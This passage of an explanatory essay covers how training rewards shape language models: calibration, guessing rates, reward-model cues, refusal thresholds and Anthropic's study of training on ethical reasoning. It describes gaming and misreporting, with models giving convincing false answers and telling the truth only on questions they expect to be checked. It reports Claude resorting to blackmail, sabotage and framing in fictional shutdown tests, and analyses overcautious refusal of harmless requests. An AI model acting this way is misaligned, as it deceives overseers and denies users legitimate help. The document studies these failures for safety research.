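The stated confidence differed far more. After right-or-wrong training, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.37, which is what a model would get by giving every answer 100% confidence. Its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance (AUROC 0.50). With the new reward, the gap was 0.03 and the AUROC was 0.69. On six other data sets, the gap was 0.40 before either kind of training, 0.46 after right-or-wrong training, and 0.21 with the new reward.

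The comparison is somewhat unfair to right-or-wrong training, which did not teach the model to state its confidence. But prompting that model to analyse its uncertainty first only reduced the gap from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the new reward had a gap of 0.09 even when the researchers told it to skip the analysis, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

### How often current models guess

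The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models answer wrongly when they could have declined. It divides the number of wrong answers by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly. On the firm's *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge from autumn 2026, the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for its predecessor. That result is only roughly comparable because it predates version 1.1, which dropped the questions that had become too easy.

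A low rate alone does not show that a model can distinguish questions it can answer correctly from those it can't, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. The firm also publishes a net score, which rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and ignores refusals. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46, although it had the highest accuracy, with 68% of its answers correct.

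The net score appears to be the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong. If so, Fable 5.1 answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, while Carbon answered about 59% correctly and 5% wrongly. Carbon therefore ranks below Fable 5.1 when only correct answers count, but above it when each wrong answer also loses a point.

On the same assumption, about 93% of Carbon's answers were correct. Declining questions at random could hardly have produced this result, since even the most accurate model got only 68% of all the questions right. Carbon must have some ability to distinguish questions it can answer correctly from those it can't, and it uses that ability to choose which to decline.

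This is a large change from a year earlier, when Artificial Analysis (2025) found that even the best models gave only slightly more correct answers than wrong ones on the original test. The scores measure only the finished models, so they do not show how much of the improvement came from new rewards.

### True and convincing answers

Human raters also may not know the right answer. Suppose a model can give either a convincing answer or a plain one. The convincing answer is true on 80% of questions, and the plain answer is true on the other 20%. Raters who check the answers approve only true ones, while those who don't check approve the convincing answer 90% of the time and the plain one 70% of the time.

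Let k be the share of answers that raters check. On a question where the plain answer is the true one, switching to it changes the expected approval by

k + 0.7(1 − k) − 0.9(1 − k) = 1.2k − 0.2

This is negative unless raters check more than a sixth of the answers. Below that level, the model does best to give the convincing answer every time, so it gains nothing from learning to recognise the truth, whether raters check 10% of the answers or none. Being able to recognise the truth is worth 0.02 per question if raters check a quarter of the answers, and 0.2 if they check them all.

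Partial checking also makes it useful for a model to distinguish questions that will be checked from those that won't. If raters check a quarter of the questions and the model can recognise which ones, it can give true answers to those and convincing answers to the rest. That raises its average approval by 0.05, more than twice as much as giving true answers throughout. Choosing which answers to check at random is therefore a sensible precaution, because it leaves no pattern for the model to learn.

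### Surface cues in reward models

Raters cannot score every answer a model produces in training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer people prefer. The developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A distinction can therefore be lost in the raters' judgments or in the reward model.

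Suppose raters prefer the longer answer in 75% of comparisons and the more accurate one in 60%. Under log loss, a reward model that uses only length lowers its loss by 0.131, and one that uses only accuracy lowers it by 0.020. Length therefore reduces the loss more than six times as much, and it is also much easier to compute. The raters do care about accuracy, but so weakly that a slight difficulty in learning to detect it could keep the reward model from doing so.

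*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that a reward which favours length and confidence over accuracy will push a language model towards detailed fabrications. Gans works out how this depends on the strength of the training. In the standard method, the language model is trained to maximise

expected reward − λ × (distance from the pretrained model)

The distance is an information-theoretic measure of how far the probabilities of the model's answers have moved. The solution is to multiply the pretrained model's probability of each answer by e^(r/λ), where r is the answer's reward, and then rescale the probabilities to add up to 1. Rational inattention gives the same formula, but with the learner's overall answer frequencies in place of the pretrained model's probabilities.

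If the reward is accurate, this always makes good answers more likely. Gans represents a flawed reward as

r = α × q + (1 − α) × s

where q is the true probability that an answer is acceptable, s is a spurious feature such as confident wording, and α measures how well the reward matches its purpose. Take two answers that are equally likely at first. A true, plain one has q = 0.9 and s = 0.2, and a false, convincing one has q = 0.2 and s = 1. With α = 0.5, their rewards are 0.55 and 0.60. The false answer's probability rises from 50% to 62% if λ is 0.1, and to over 99% if λ is 0.01. The small error in the reward has become a near certainty of giving the wrong answer.

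Stronger training favours whichever answer has the higher reward, and with α = 0.6 that would be the true answer. Gans advises developers who doubt their reward to choose a larger λ, which limits the damage but also the benefit.

The formula describes which answers a model gives, and it assumes that training can adjust the probability of each answer separately. A real model may not be able to distinguish true answers from false ones. A flawed reward then does further harm because it doesn't reward the model for learning the difference.

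### Human feedback builds in one set of priorities

Gans describes human feedback as a form of preference embedding, because it builds one way of weighing several goals into the language model. Suppose one answer scores 1 for helpfulness and 0.5 for caution, and another scores 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for caution. If helpfulness has a weight of 0.8 and caution 0.2, the first answer scores 0.90 overall and the second 0.68. With the weights reversed, the first scores 0.60 and the second 0.92. A model trained heavily with the first weights will almost always give the first answer, even to a user who needs the second.

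The alternative is to leave the language model closer to its pretrained state, generate several answers, and choose among them using weights that suit the situation. Gans proves that an ideal version of this method does better when the priorities vary and the training is strong enough. The method is slower and more expensive because the system has to produce many answers for each one it shows.

The ideal version also assumes that something can score the answers correctly. If the scorer cannot distinguish true answers from convincing ones, picking the highest-scoring of a hundred answers will tend to select the most convincing one. The method lets developers change their priorities later, but it does not supply a distinction that neither the language model nor the scorer has learned.

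### Harmful and harmful-looking requests

A programmer who asks how to kill a process is using violent language for an ordinary task. If a model refuses to help, either it failed to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones that resemble them, or it distinguished them and refused anyway.

Suppose 20% of suspicious-looking requests are harmful. Helping with a harmful request has a loss of 10, and refusing a harmless one has a loss of 1. Refusing everything gives an expected loss of 0.8 and helping with everything gives 2, so a model that can tell the requests apart can reduce its expected loss by 0.8 compared with refusing everything. If the objective does not penalise needless refusals, refusing everything has no loss, and telling the requests apart cannot reduce it further. Raising the loss for harmful help to 100 does not change the reduction in either case.

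A developer who responds to every dangerous answer by increasing the penalty for danger will therefore make the model refuse more often, without strengthening its training incentive to learn which requests are dangerous. That incentive comes from penalising needless refusals and including enough harmless requests that look harmful. If 99% of the suspicious-looking requests in training were harmful, learning the distinction would improve the model's score by only 0.01 per request, because alarming words would already predict harm almost perfectly.

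Many systems also use a separate classifier to judge whether a request or an answer is acceptable. Gans applies the separation theorem to these classifiers and recommends training them with a proper loss and setting the thresholds afterward.

With the losses above, the system should refuse when the probability of harm exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. A service for children might set the loss for harmful help at 50, which lowers the threshold to about 2%, and it could use the same classifier. If a system can also send a case to a human reviewer at a loss of 0.5, it should help when the risk is below 5%, refuse when it is above 50%, and ask the reviewer in between. This system needs to distinguish a 10% risk from a 60% one, but training a classifier only to decide between helping and refusing would not have rewarded it for learning that distinction.

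However, a proper loss does not correct errors in the labels. If labellers react to alarming words, the classifier will learn the probability that a labeller calls a request harmful, which can be perfectly calibrated to the labels and still be a poor guide to harm.

### Training on actions and training on reasons

Training examples can all show the right behaviour without showing why it is right. Anthropic encountered this problem in fictional scenarios where its model Claude works with little supervision and could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) measured the average rate of misbehaviour across three such tests, which covered blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime.

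Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenarios, keeping only responses in which the assistant behaved well. This reduced the rate of misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. They then generated the responses with extra instructions that encouraged ethical reasoning, and removed the instructions before training. In these responses, the assistant tended to explain its values as well as decline to misbehave, and training on them reduced the rate to about 3%.

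The researchers matched the action in both sets, so the difference must come from the rest of the text. One likely reason is that the first responses came from Claude's own ordinary behaviour. Claude already behaved well in 78% of the tests, so its log loss on such responses was probably low and left it little to learn. The explanations were less predictable, and Claude could reduce the loss further only by learning what they had in common.

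Another data set was less like the tests. In it, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice, drawing on Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Three million tokens of this advice reduced misbehaviour on the tests as much as a set of test-like scenarios 28 times larger. When the researchers skipped the final step, in which Claude rewrote each response to fit the constitution better, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

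The two kinds of training differed most on a separate automated audit that covers many other kinds of misbehaviour. Training on test-like scenarios did not improve the results there, while the model trained on advice did best overall. This would happen if the model could use another cue in training instead of learning the intended distinction. In the test-like scenarios, a model can do well by recognising the set-up, in which an assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, but that cue does not help with other kinds of misconduct. A user's dilemma about a copyright dispute contains no such set-up, so the model has to rely on something more general.

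The experiment does not isolate this explanation, because the advice differed from the scenarios in topic, format and style as well as in its reasons. Kutasov and colleagues say they do not fully understand why several of their methods work. They repeated some of the comparisons with 8,000 transcripts in every set and got similar results, so the number of transcripts was not the cause. The experiments mostly used models from two of Anthropic's smaller classes.

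The researchers also attribute the original failure partly to cases missing from training. Nearly all of Claude's earlier safety training consisted of conversations without tools, and they conclude that in unfamiliar settings the model fell back on patterns from pretraining, including stories about dangerous AI. In one test, Claude misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave the AI a different name. Adding tool descriptions to the safety training made the misbehaviour fall somewhat faster, even though the tools were no use for the requests.

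Training on both documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well also helped, lowering the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) report in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models with identical fine-tuning can adopt different values if they were trained on different documents beforehand. The fine-tuning examples evidently fitted more than one set of values, and the earlier documents determined which set the model learned.

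### What pretraining may already supply

These results support an objection to the whole argument. A modern language model has learned from an enormous range of text before anyone trains it on ratings or rewards, so it may already be able to tell knowledge from guesses, truth from persuasion, and harm from the appearance of harm. A flawed reward would then affect only whether the model uses these distinctions. Three million tokens of advice seem far too few to teach ethics from scratch, so training on them probably drew on what Claude had already learned.

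There is a good theoretical reason to expect pretraining to teach a model the difference between knowing and guessing. Pretraining uses log loss, which is a proper scoring rule, so a model minimizes its expected loss by predicting the true probabilities. Kalai and colleagues point to OpenAI's GPT-4, whose probabilities for the options in multiple-choice questions were well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

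Damani and colleagues' results show that some of this information can survive right-or-wrong training. On the questions with missing paragraphs, the stated confidence of the model trained this way was useless, but the probability it gave to the words of its answer separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.72. That is slightly better than the 0.69 for the stated confidence of the model trained to report its confidence. The first model had kept information about its own reliability but did not use it when stating its confidence.

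The evidence is weaker in mathematics, where the probability of the answer had an AUROC of only 0.52. A model has usually settled on an answer in its reasoning before writing it, so a high probability may show only that the answer follows from the reasoning. A linear probe on the model's last layer reached 0.65, so the model held some information about its mistakes. A second language model, trained to judge the written solutions, reached 0.78. Part of that difference may come from knowledge that the first model lacked, or held in a form that a linear probe could not detect.

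The objection also changes less than it seems to. A distinction's value is defined by what a model gains from acting on it, so if that value is zero, the objective gives the model no reason to learn the distinction, or to use it if it has already been learned. Keeping the model close to its pretrained state can preserve good behavior for a while, and Damani and colleagues trained without any such constraint, which may have made their baseline worse. But the constraint only slows the change, and it also preserves bad behavior learned in pretraining.

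Pretraining is least likely to help with distinctions that few people have written about. Text contains plenty of discussion of blackmail and of which chemicals are poisonous, but much less about whether a new 100,000-line program has a hidden flaw or whether an original scientific argument is sound. Such distinctions are also the hardest for raters to judge and for models to learn. A model rewarded when raters approve of such programs could become steadily better at making them look correct, without its pretraining or its reward teaching it to recognise the flawed ones.
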